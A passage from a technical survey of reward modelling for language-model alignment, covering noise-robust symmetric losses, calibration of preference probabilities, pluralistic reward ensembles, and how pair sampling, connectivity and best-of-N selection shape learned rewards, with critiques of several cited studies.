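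The sigmoid loss is symmetric, which means that $f(t)+f(-t)$ is the same constant $K$ for every $t$. Nishimori and colleagues use such losses because they cancel random labelling errors. Suppose each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, below one half. A record whose correct loss is $f(t)$ then has an expected loss of

$$(1-\varepsilon)f(t) + \varepsilon\big(K-f(t)\big) = (1-2\varepsilon)f(t) + \varepsilon K.$$

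The expected loss on noisy labels is an increasing function of the expected loss on correct labels. So if one reward model has a lower expected loss than another on the noisy labels, it also has a lower expected loss on the correct ones. This holds whatever family the two models come from, and comparing them doesn't require knowing the error rate.

The same algebra shows that scores fitted with a symmetric loss can order responses but cannot measure how much better one is than another. For a preference probability $\eta$, the expected loss is $(2\eta-1)f(t) + (1-\eta)K$. Whenever $\eta$ is above one half, the best $t$ is wherever $f$ is lowest, whether $\eta$ is 0.51 or 0.99. Random flips change the strength of a preference but not which response is ahead, so they do not change the best $t$. For the sigmoid loss, the best $t$ is infinite for every uneven preference, so the penalty $\beta$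 has no effect at the exact optimum, as with DPO on unanimous pairs.

Nishimori and colleagues also claim that minimising any classification-calibrated loss over rewards gives the correct ranking, if a true reward agrees with every majority and every pair can occur. Xing's example satisfies these conditions, but the logistic loss ranks it wrongly. The proof assumes that one set of scores can give the optimal difference for every pair at once. For the logistic loss, this is possible only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The ramp loss, which is also symmetric, falls in a straight line from 1 at $t=-1$ to 0 at $t=1$ and is flat elsewhere. Any difference of at least 1 in favour of the majority's choice is optimal for this loss, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 are optimal for all three pairs in the example, and minimising the loss gives the correct ranking. The result of Calauzènes and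 colleagues doesn't apply to the ramp loss because it isn't convex, which also makes it harder to minimise reliably.

Labelling errors may favour the response in one position. Nishimori and colleagues argue that swapping the two responses in a record makes errors equally likely in both directions. They prove that the two error rates are equal overall, but not that they are equal for each pair, and the conclusion can fail unless the order of the responses is random. Suppose A always comes first, annotators prefer it to B 45 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of the labels that favour B are wrongly recorded as favouring A. The records then show A winning 67 per cent of the time, and no loss function can recover the true majority from them. If A came first in only half the records, it would win 47 per cent of the time overall, and B would correctly rank higher.

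The experiments used errors that were equally likely in both directions. In the first experiment, a small network learned to score images of handwritten digits from 10,000 comparisons, with larger digits preferred more often. With correct labels, the network ranked 89.8 per cent of test pairs correctly when trained with the logistic loss, 91.2 per cent with the sigmoid loss and 92.2 per cent with the ramp loss. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, the figures were 58.3, 68.8 and 70.8 per cent.

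They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its answers with reference answers. When they flipped 40 per cent of the labels, DPO's win rate fell from 60.3 to 55.5 per cent, and the sigmoid loss's fell from 63.3 to 60.7 per cent. A variant of DPO that corrects for a known error rate did no better than DPO, even though it was given the true rate. The sigmoid loss did better than DPO even with the original labels, perhaps because those labels contain mistakes, or because all the methods used the same value of $\beta$, which Tang and colleagues found can exaggerate the differences between losses.

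Real labelling errors are also unlikely to be uniform across pairs. Nishimori and colleagues note that annotators probably mislabel similar responses more often than distinct ones. Under a symmetric loss, each pair's weight is then multiplied by its own $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the pair is mislabelled. If no model in the family fits every pair, the loss on noisy labels may therefore favour a different model from the loss on correct labels.

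## When a predicted preference probability can be trusted

Choosing between two responses requires only ranking them correctly. The predicted probabilities must also be accurate for RLHF, which uses the sizes of score differences, and for a developer who wants to identify doubtful comparisons for people to check.

A model is calibrated if, for every $q$, annotators prefer the first response in a fraction $q$ of the comparisons to which the model gives probability $q$. Few comparisons receive exactly the same prediction, so researchers sort the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

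$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{freq}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|.$$

Bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ comparisons. In that bin, $\text{conf}_b$ is the average prediction and $\text{freq}_b$ is the fraction of comparisons that the first response won.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which a language model judged 490 pairs of answers. In the bin for probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, the judge gave answer A an average probability of 0.69, but A won only 46 per cent of the time, an error of 0.23. The errors in the other four bins were 0.05, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.12. The simple average of all five errors is 0.12, whereas expected calibration error (ECE) would weight each bin's error by the number of pairs in the bin.

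### A calibration error of zero can mean very little

Measured calibration depends on the order in which the responses are listed. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the preferred item always comes second, so the calibration diagrams cover only half the range of probabilities. Always putting the preferred item in the same position can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose annotators prefer one response in each pair 70 per cent of the time, and a model predicts exactly that. If every record lists the preferred response first, the model gives the first response a probability of 0.7 in 70 per cent of records and 0.3 in the rest, which averages 0.58. But the first response is preferred in every record, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.42. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate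 their own uncertainty, avoids this problem by including every comparison in both orders, with opposite labels.

If a dataset includes each pair of responses in both orders, or orders each pair at random, the first response wins half the time. A model that always predicts 0.5 is then perfectly calibrated, even though its prediction doesn't depend on the responses. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns more generally that binned calibration measures give good scores to a model that returns the dataset's average for every input.

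Suppose annotators prefer one response 90 per cent of the time in half the pairs and 60 per cent of the time in the other half. The table compares four models on new comparisons in random order. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is 1 or 0.

| Probability given to the response that most annotators prefer | ECE | Accuracy | Brier score | Log-loss |
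|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every pair | 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 on every pair | 0 | 75% | 0.188 | 0.562 |
| 0.9 and 0.6, the true values | 0 | 75% | 0.165 | 0.499 |
| 0.988 and 0.692 | 0.09 | 75% | 0.173 | 0.572 |

Even calibration and the highest possible accuracy together are not enough. The model that predicts 0.75 on every pair has both, but it cannot tell a strong preference from a weak one. To see what calibration leaves out, let $c(q)$ be how often the first response actually wins when the model predicts $q$. The average squared error in the probabilities is

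$$\mathbb{E}(\eta-q)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big(c(q)-q\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big(\eta-c(q)\big)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. The second term is large when the model gives the same prediction to pairs with very different preference probabilities. It is 0.085 for the constant prediction of 0.5 and 0.0225 for the constant prediction of 0.75. The Brier score and the log-loss are proper losses, so they penalise both kinds of error, and one of them should be reported with any calibration figure.

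It also helps to check calibration within groups of comparisons. If annotators choose the longer response 60 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts 0.5 is 0.1 too low when the first response is longer. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses this constant prediction to prove that a perfectly calibrated model can be biased within a group. Multicalibration is the stronger requirement that a model be calibrated within every group on a list.

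### The scale of the scores

The last model in the table predicts twice the true log-odds. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant never changes a ranking, but it changes every probability other than 0.5. In the running example, doubling the scores turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.778 into 0.69, 0.84 and 0.92.

The constant $\beta$ in RLHF can cancel this error. With scores multiplied by $c$, the optimal policy is proportional to

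$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{c\,r(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/c)}.$$

Multiplying the scores by $c$ gives the same optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. For example, doubling the scores and keeping $\beta=1$ gives the same policy as keeping the scores and setting $\beta=0.5$. A developer who picks $\beta$ by testing the trained policies will therefore correct a uniform error in scale without measuring it.

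One value of $\beta$ cannot correct errors that differ between prompts. If the scores are right for one prompt and doubled for another, any $\beta$ gives the wrong trade-off for at least one of them. *InfAlign* (2024) offers indirect evidence that scores behave differently from prompt to prompt. It plots a reward model's scores for 100 responses to each of ten prompts against the responses' ranks. For most prompts, the points lie far from a straight line, and the pattern varies by prompt. *InfAlign* calls this miscalibration, but it does not test any preference probability.

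### Why a proper loss does not ensure calibration

The true probability minimises a proper loss only in expectation, but training minimises the average loss on a finite dataset, using a model that may be unable to represent the true probabilities.

If a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying its scores by any constant above 1 lowers the loss on every pair. Training can therefore keep enlarging the scores long after the ranking has stopped improving. Suppose the model always gives the response it prefers a probability of 0.99 but is right on only 75 per cent of new comparisons. Its log-loss on them is 1.16, worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning 0.5 every time. If it kept the same preferences but gave them a probability of 0.75, its log-loss would be 0.56. Dividing all the scores by a constant, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out comparisons, would correct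 this model's probabilities.

A misspecified model can be poorly calibrated even with unlimited data. In Xing's example, the best logistic fit gives B over A a probability of 0.53, A over C 0.73 and B over C 0.75. The true probabilities are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.88, so each prediction is wrong by about 13 percentage points. But with ten equal bins, the predictions of 0.73 and 0.75 fall in the same bin, and their errors cancel because one is too high and the other too low. The ECE is therefore only about 0.04, which would count as good calibration in most of the studies below.

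A misspecified model can also be perfectly calibrated. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, the best fit predicts 0.5 for every pair. If the order within each pair is random, the first item wins half the time, so the model's calibration error is zero.

### Calibration for whole rankings

Some uses need more than pairs. Picking the best of four responses, for example, requires the probability that each one is the best. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, define calibration for models that predict a distribution over rankings of several items:

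- *Full-rank calibration*: whenever the model predicts a particular distribution over complete rankings, the rankings occur with those frequencies.
- *Rankwise calibration*: among the cases in which the model gives one particular ranking a probability of 0.3, that ranking occurs 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other ranking and probability.
- *Sub-k calibration*: for any $k$ of the items, the predicted distribution over their relative order matches the frequencies. Sub-2 calibration is calibration for pairs.
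- *Top-k calibration*: the predicted distribution over which items fill the first $k$ places, and in what order, matches the frequencies.

Full-rank calibration implies all the others. In general, none of the others implies it, and neither sub-k nor top-k calibration implies the other. But top-$(m-1)$ calibration is the same as full-rank calibration, because the first $m-1$ of $m$ places determine the last. Sub-k and top-k calibration also have weaker, rankwise versions, which concern one partial ranking at a time. Thies and colleagues state that the rankwise version of sub-k calibration is strictly weaker for every $k$ from 2 to $m-1$. This can't be right for $k=2$, because a pair has only two orders, so one probability fixes the whole distribution.

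A model can predict every pairwise preference correctly and still be wrong about how often an option is ranked first. Suppose all six rankings of A, B and C are equally common, but a model gives A > B > C and C > B > A a probability of 1/3 each and the other four 1/12 each. Every pairwise probability is then 0.5, which is correct. But the model gives B a 1/6 probability of being ranked first, when the true probability is 1/3.

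The example also works with the two distributions exchanged, which is closer to a reward model's situation. If annotators' rankings follow the uneven distribution, equal scores give the correct probability for every pair but overstate how often B is ranked first.

Thies and colleagues tested several ranking methods on film ratings and on rankings of six German political parties. A method that trains a separate classifier for each pair was the best calibrated on pairs. When they converted its pairwise probabilities into scores under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Luce's choice rule to rankings, calibration became poor. They also caution against using expected calibration error (ECE) for long rankings. There are more than a trillion ways to order 15 films, so predicted probabilities are tiny and absolute errors are close to zero whatever the model's quality. They advise checking calibration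 on pairs first and moving to longer rankings only if it is good.

They then measured reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four responses to each prompt, one of them correct. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for the overall benchmark score. Among the categories, it was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The appendix computes each response's probability by dividing its reward by the sum of the four rewards, but Bradley–Terry scores must be exponentiated first. Without that step, scores of 1.253, 0.847 and 0 would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 instead of 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15, and adding a constant to every score would change the probabilities. This may be just a notation error, but if the code followed the printed formula, the study did not measure the calibration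 of Bradley–Terry probabilities.

These definitions don't specify whose preferences the probabilities should match. In the political data, each input describes one survey respondent, so a predicted probability has to match the share of respondents with that same prediction who hold the preference. In RewardBench 2, it has to match how often a response is correct, which reflects neither one person's uncertainty nor disagreement between people.

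### Matching the shares of a population

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, explicitly ask for population shares. They assume that each annotator has a firm preference on every pair, and write $p^*$ for the share who prefer $y$ to $y'$. In place of one reward model they use an ensemble of $k$ reward functions $r_j$ with weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to one. Each member votes for the response it scores higher, and the ensemble's prediction is the weighted share of votes:

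$$\hat p(x,y,y') = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,y)>r_j(x,y')\big].$$

The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average of $(\hat p-p^*)^2$ over prompts and pairs of responses from a base model is at most $\varepsilon$. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because the predicted share has to be right for each pair. A constant prediction of 0.5 therefore fails unless opinion is evenly divided on every pair.

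A small ensemble can come close to the true vote shares. If we draw $k$ annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally, the ensemble's vote share on any pair has variance $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The mean squared error, averaged over random draws, is therefore at most $1/(4k)$, so at least one ensemble does that well. With 25 members, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. Finding an ensemble that matches the shares exactly is much harder, and Halpern and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even with one prompt and every true share known.

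A well-matched ensemble might still contain members that disagree with annotators unusually often. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each member disagrees with a random annotator on a random pair, and call the member an outlier if this rate exceeds $\beta$ times the lowest rate any reward function could achieve, plus $(\beta+1)\sqrt\varepsilon$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) For $\beta\ge2$, outliers make up at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the ensemble's weight, and one can remove them while keeping the calibration error below $(\sqrt\varepsilon+1/(\beta-1))^2$.

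The theorem guarantees little for divided populations. In MultiPref, one of the paper's datasets, the majority's average share is 63 per cent, so even the best reward function disagrees with a random annotator about 37 per cent of the time. With $\beta=3$, this puts the threshold above 1, so nothing can count as an outlier. A smaller $\beta$ allows outliers to hold more than half the weight.

Another theorem bounds the difference between an ensemble's error on a dataset and its error on the population, after allowing for sampling noise in the shares. This bound is also loose. For eight reward functions that are weighted sums of 4,096 features, it would take about 12 billion comparisons to bring the bound down to 0.1.

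In practice, they train one reward model on the observed shares, then train each further model on the remaining error and adjust the weights. They built ensembles of eight reward models from Llama 3 8B on four datasets. Three datasets averaged between 3.5 and 7.6 human annotators per comparison, and the fourth used ten reward models instead of people. On held-out prompts, two to four members were enough to beat the best possible single reward function, and the gains tapered off at about six.

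That baseline is weak, because a single function's vote counts as 0 or 1. When 63 per cent of annotators prefer a response, voting for it gives a squared error of $0.37^2$, or 0.137, while predicting 0.5 gives $0.13^2$, or 0.017. A constant 0.5 beats the best single vote on every pair where the majority is below 75 per cent. A harder test would be a comparison with an ordinary reward model's predicted probabilities, which can match a 63 per cent share.

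Unlike a single set of probabilities, the ensemble provides several coherent viewpoints, each of which can train its own policy. However, the share of policies that favor a response need not match the share of members that vote for it. Suppose a member votes for $y$ over $y'$ because it scores $y$ higher by 1, but the reference policy produces $y'$ three times as often as $y$. With a KL coefficient of 1, the policy trained on that member's scores still produces $y'$ slightly more often than $y$. Halpern and colleagues justify counting votes as an approximation for a small KL coefficient, and they did not train the policies. They checked the members' diversity by having each rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings differed.

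Matching the population on every pair also doesn't determine how often each option is the favourite, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose all six rankings of A, B and C are equally common. An ensemble of two members, one with the ranking A, B, C and the other with C, B, A, matches every pair exactly, but neither member ranks B first, while a third of the population does.

### How well calibrated current models are

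*RewardUQ* trained reward models with four methods of estimating uncertainty on about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. ECE was below 0.1 for all four methods at the two model sizes it examined closely, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. However, *RewardUQ* had already excluded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data, so these models were selected partly for low ECE. The smaller models also gave many predictions near 0.5, which keeps ECE low without showing much knowledge of the preferences.

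Other calibration results measure different things. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE below 3 per cent for reward models on RM-Bench, after using half of the benchmark's data to fit a curve that converts score differences into confidence. The result shows that larger score differences go with more reliable choices, but the raw scores may have implied quite different probabilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reduced ECE on RewardBench from 26.7 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter baseline to 5.2 per cent, but this ECE was for predicting whether a response is bad, normal or good, not which of two responses people prefer. In *CHARM* (2025), calibration means adjusting a reward model so that its win rates between language models agree better with Chatbot Arena. Agreement also improved for two language models not used in the adjustment.

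*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges are often overconfident. On the 490 pairs described earlier, the average bin error was 0.12 when the judge stated a probability, but 0.27 when the researchers took it from the probabilities of the judge's output tokens, most of which were close to 0 or 1. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) ask the judge about each pair in both orders and average the answers, which gave a better signal of uncertainty than the usual alternatives. The method abstains on pairs where the judge is too uncertain. With a limit of 10 per cent on errors among the judgements it kept, the observed rate was between 9.7 and 9.9 per cent. The limit is guaranteed only if new comparisons resemble those used to set the threshold for abstaining.

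*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* uses numerical representations of the answers to identify different kinds of comparison, then recalibrates a judge separately for each kind. On five datasets with Muse Glimmer 30B as the judge, average accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points and log-loss fell by about 24 per cent. The median reduction in calibration error was 64 per cent when comparisons were grouped by answer position, 60 per cent when grouped by length, and 46 per cent when grouped by whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. Rescaling all scores by one constant could not have raised accuracy, but a correction that differs between kinds of comparison can reverse a choice. The correction also learns from human labels on the same datasets, so part of the gain may come from its acting as a second preference model.

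Few studies have tested whether recalibrating a reward model improves the policy trained on it. *RewardUQ* excludes policy training from its scope, Thies and colleagues leave the effect on fine-tuning to future work, and *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* tests only the judge. A fair experiment would need to tune $\beta$ separately for the original and recalibrated scores. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of calibration could come entirely from a change in the effective strength of the KL penalty.

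## How the choice of pairs affects what is learned

A dataset of comparisons depends on what annotators prefer and which pairs they compare. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the model being trained can express the true scores, the choice of pairs affects only how precisely training estimates those scores, provided the pairs link all the responses together. If the Bradley–Terry model fails, the choice also changes the scores that training converges to as the data grows.

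### What the theorems assume about the pairs

The results in earlier sections rely on several assumptions about sampling:

- *Independent records.* Finite-sample bounds treat $n$ comparisons as $n$ independent draws.
- *Both responses from one source.* Wills and colleagues define triangle-curl for responses drawn independently from a single distribution, and the derivation of IPO's loss needs the same.
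- *Winner and loser from two sources.* The condition that Pukdee and colleagues give for the Bradley–Terry model requires winners from one distribution and, separately, losers from another.
- *Every relevant pair possible.* Recovering an annotator's density requires that any pair can occur, and IPO requires a source that can produce every response the reference policy can.

Developers often collect comparisons by asking an annotator to rank several responses and then splitting the ranking into pairs. A ranking of four responses yields six comparisons, but they are not independent, because if A ranks above B and B above C, A must also rank above C. If all rankings of $K$ responses are equally common, the number of comparisons that a given response wins has a variance $(K+1)/3$ times as large as it would with independent comparisons. The factor is 1.7 for four responses and 3.3 for nine. If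 a developer splits 10,000 rankings of four responses into 60,000 records, a bound that assumes independent records is only safe with $n = 10{,}000$, the number of rankings.

Stored datasets also tend to contain responses from older models, so the pairs that matter for a new policy may be rare or missing.

Some developers keep only pairs with a clear winner, which can change the preference probabilities. Suppose three annotators judge each pair and the developer drops every pair on which they disagree. If each annotator independently prefers $y$ with probability 0.8, all three choose $y$ with probability 0.512 and all three choose $y'$ with probability 0.008, so $y$ wins 98.5 per cent of the remaining records. This filter triples the log-odds of every pair. The Bradley–Terry model still holds if it held before, but all the scores triple, which has the same effect on an RLHF policy as dividing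 $\beta$ by three. A filter that depends only on the responses, such as a minimum gap between their scores under an existing reward model, changes how often each pair appears but not its preference probability.

### When no scores fit, pair frequencies decide the order

Because the logistic loss weights each pair by how often it appears, pair frequencies determine the result in the earlier cycle, where annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.7 each:

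| Pairs in the data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C, equally often | 1.69 | 0.85 | 0 | A, B, C |
| B–C and C–A, equally often | 0 | 1.69 | 0.85 | B, C, A |
| C–A and A–B, equally often | 0.85 | 0 | 1.69 | C, A, B |
| A–B and B–C 45% each, C–A 10% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0 | A, B, C |
| All three, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |

In the first three rows the scores fit the data perfectly, so no one could detect the cycle from the records. The model in the first row predicts that annotators will choose A over C 84 per cent of the time, but they choose C 70 per cent of the time. A small change in the proportions of the pairs can break the tie in the last row. If A–B and B–C each make up 34 per cent of the comparisons and C–A makes up 32 per cent, the fitted order is again A, B, C, though the scores are very close.

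The choice of pairs can also change the learned ranking when preferences have a consistent order. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* for IPO, which scores a response by its average probability of beating a response drawn from the sampling distribution. Suppose, as before, that annotators prefer A to B and A to C with probability 0.6 each, and B to C with probability 0.88. If the three responses are equally common, IPO scores B above A, as the logistic loss does. If C makes up less than about 26 per cent of the sampled responses, IPO scores A highest.

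Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences under which a response that beats every other by majority is not ranked first. Whenever such a response exists, some sampling distribution ranks it first, and their construction of one gives more weight to preferred responses. A collector would already need to know a good deal about the preferences to choose that distribution. For some ordered preferences, no distribution that includes every response recovers the whole order correctly.

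IPO always gives the right order if preferences are strongly transitive, which means that when A ranks above B and B above C, annotators prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both have this property.

### Which scores the comparisons can determine

The comparisons for each prompt form a graph that shows which differences in score the data can determine. Each response is a point, and a line joins two responses if the data compare them. If the preference probabilities are known and lie strictly between 0 and 1, each line fixes the difference between the scores of the two responses it joins, so a path of lines fixes the difference between the scores at its ends. If no path joins two groups of responses, adding any constant to all the scores in one group doesn't change the fit. For example, if the data compare only A with B and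 C with D, they can't show whether A is better than C.

A typical reward-modelling dataset has a single pair for each prompt, so a reward model can compare responses from different pairs only through the parameters that all its scores share. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the data determine the weights only if the feature differences between paired responses together span the feature space. For example, if both responses in every pair have the same length, the data contain no information about the weight on length, and a policy trained against the reward model may exploit whatever weight it happens to have.

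### Measuring connectivity

Being connected is a yes-or-no property, but a weak link between two groups is almost as bad as none when data are limited. Pukdee and colleagues therefore define a degree of connectivity. Let $\tilde P$ be the distribution of compared pairs, $Q$ a test distribution over prompts and responses, and $\mathcal{H}$ the class of score functions. Write $\Delta f = f(x,y)-f(x,y')$. The connectivity is

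$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim Q}\big[f(x,y)-g(x,y)\big]}.$$

The numerator measures how much two score functions disagree on the compared pairs, and the denominator measures how much they disagree on test responses, ignoring any constant difference for each prompt. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, two functions can almost agree on the training pairs but rank the test responses very differently.

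Suppose there is one prompt with $m$ responses, each response has a free score, and $Q$ is uniform. The connectivity $\lambda$ is then $m$ times the Fiedler value, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian matrix of the graph whose lines are weighted by the frequency of each pair. For three responses A, B and C, $\lambda$ is 3 if all pairs are equally common, 1.5 if the data are split equally between A–B and B–C, and 0.44 if 90 per cent of the comparisons are A–B and the rest are B–C. It is zero if the data contain only A–B comparisons.

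Pukdee and colleagues use connectivity to bound the error in score differences on test pairs. They assume independent records, preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores $r^*$ in the class, and scores between $-B$ and $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\Delta\hat r-\Delta r^*)^2\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\lambda\,c_B}\left(\hat{\mathfrak R} + M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

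where $\hat r$ is the fitted score, $\hat{\mathfrak R}$ measures the capacity of the class to fit random labels, and $M_B = \log(1+e^{2B})$. The proof has three main steps. Standard learning theory bounds the excess loss. The curvature of the logistic loss, which is at least $c_B = \sigma(2B)(1-\sigma(2B))$ over the permitted range, converts excess loss into squared error on the compared pairs. Dividing by $\lambda$ then extends the bound to test pairs.

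If $\hat{\mathfrak R}$ also shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, halving the connectivity quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee. The constant can be very large, since $c_B$ is 0.105 for $B=1$ but only 0.000045 for $B=5$.

### The separate role of the margin

A reward model can order two responses correctly even when its scores are inaccurate, as long as the error in the score difference is smaller than the true difference, called the margin. For any threshold $k$, the accuracy is therefore at least the share of test pairs whose margin is at least $k$, minus the mean squared error in the score difference divided by $k^2$. For example, if 90 per cent of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.01, the model orders at least 86 per cent of the test pairs correctly.

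Pukdee and colleagues tested the two factors separately using the synthetic setup described earlier. To test the margin, they replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order. This made the smallest margins larger and raised accuracy, mostly when there were few comparisons.

To test connectivity, the scores were kept fixed and losing responses were drawn with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha r^*}$. Negative values of $\alpha$ favour low-scoring losers (easy negatives), and positive values favour high-scoring ones (hard negatives). Estimated connectivity was 0.03 at $\alpha=-16$, peaked at 3.97 at $\alpha=-0.5$, and fell to 0.006 at $\alpha=16$. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

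To keep the target scores unchanged, the experiment had to draw winners in proportion to $e^{(\alpha+1)r^*}$. Winners and losers are therefore both mostly poor responses when $\alpha=-16$ and both mostly good when $\alpha=16$. Either extreme covers only a small part of the range of quality, so the result does not mean that it is bad to compare excellent responses with poor ones.

They also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, adjusting only a final layer on top of a fixed Llama 3.1 8B. They tested all four on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, which another reward model had relabelled.

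| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpful and harmless data) | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP (answers from Reddit) | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that margin and connectivity both matter, because SHP does better than the two datasets with larger margins but lower connectivity, and UltraFeedback does best with a large margin and moderate connectivity. Four datasets are too few to establish this, and PKU-SafeRLHF has slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The datasets also differ in who labelled them, so some may agree better with the reward model that labelled the test pairs.

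The connectivity values themselves are hard to interpret. In the version of the measure used for this experiment, connectivity is 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's connectivity with its own test set was 0.0009. The calculation takes the smallest of thousands of ratios estimated from 10,000 comparisons, so sampling noise may account for much of the gap.

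### Choosing the best of several responses

A popular way to choose pairs is to generate $N$ responses to a prompt, select the best, and pair it with the worst or a random other response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study how $N$ affects the learned reward. They assume that a judge always identifies the truly best response. The better response then wins every comparison, so no finite scores minimise the logistic loss unless the class of reward functions limits them.

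A variant in which the loser is drawn independently of the winner has an exact solution. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random response is no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it is strictly worse. The best of $N$ responses is $y$ with probability $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$, and the learned score is the logarithm of the ratio of this probability to the probability of drawing $y$ once. Suppose the model produces responses A, B and C, ranked from best to worst, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

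| | $N=2$ | $N=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that A beats B in the data | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Probability that B beats C in the data | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Share of comparisons that are B–C | 39% | 11% |
| Connectivity with free scores | 2.68 | 1.88 |

The scores rank the responses correctly for every $N$, but the size of the differences between scores depends on $N$ and on how often the model produces each response, not on how much better one response is than another. The practical methods approach the corresponding independent variants as $N$ grows, as long as the class bounds the scores.

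A larger $N$ increases margins but reduces connectivity, because most comparisons then involve the top response. For the variant in the table, connectivity levels off at about 1.37, since A is still compared with both B and C. If the loser is instead the worst of a separate set of $N$ responses, connectivity falls towards zero because almost every comparison is between A and C.

In a synthetic test, a larger $N$ gave higher accuracy when comparisons were few, but $N=2$ did at least as well from 8,192 comparisons onwards and was up to 10 percentage points better than $N=8$ at 131,072. On UltraFeedback prompts, larger values of $N$ also helped when comparisons were few, but with more comparisons $N=2$ matched them without beating them.

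Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce, but this advice depends on how annotators find the best response. Finding the best of $N$ responses through pairwise judgements takes $N-1$ judgements, because every response except the winner must lose once. The paper gives the number as about $\log_2 N$, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. On UltraFeedback, 2,048 comparisons with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with $N=2$, but the first dataset would take 30,720 pairwise judgements and the second 8,192. A large $N$ saves labelling effort only if annotators can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as they might with images.

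### Coverage of the responses a policy may produce

A policy's test distribution includes the responses it learns to produce. Theorists call the requirement that the data include such responses *coverage*. *Global* coverage requires that the data source can produce any response that a permitted policy might produce. *Partial* coverage requires only that the data include the responses of some good policy.

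*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO needs global coverage. Without it, a policy can predict preferences accurately on the data while assigning probability to a response that the reference policy never produces. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective is then infinite, so the policy's value is minus infinity. IPO can fail even when it minimizes its loss on the data distribution. RLHF avoids this failure because it computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy during training, which keeps the policy to responses that the reference policy can produce.

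*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that even with unlimited comparisons, DPO's convergence to the RLHF optimum depends on which responses the data source can generate. It also argues that no fixed dataset is likely to provide enough coverage for a state-of-the-art model.

Changing the loss can reduce the coverage that the data needs. A policy can reach the lowest DPO loss while giving most of its probability to a response that nobody compared, as in the earlier example with data only on A and B. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) adds a term to the loss that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the winners in the dataset. Its guarantee needs only partial coverage, meaning the data must include comparisons like those between a good target policy and a fixed baseline policy. The added term is a drawback when the winners are mediocre,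 because it trains the policy to imitate them.

### Sampling from the current policy

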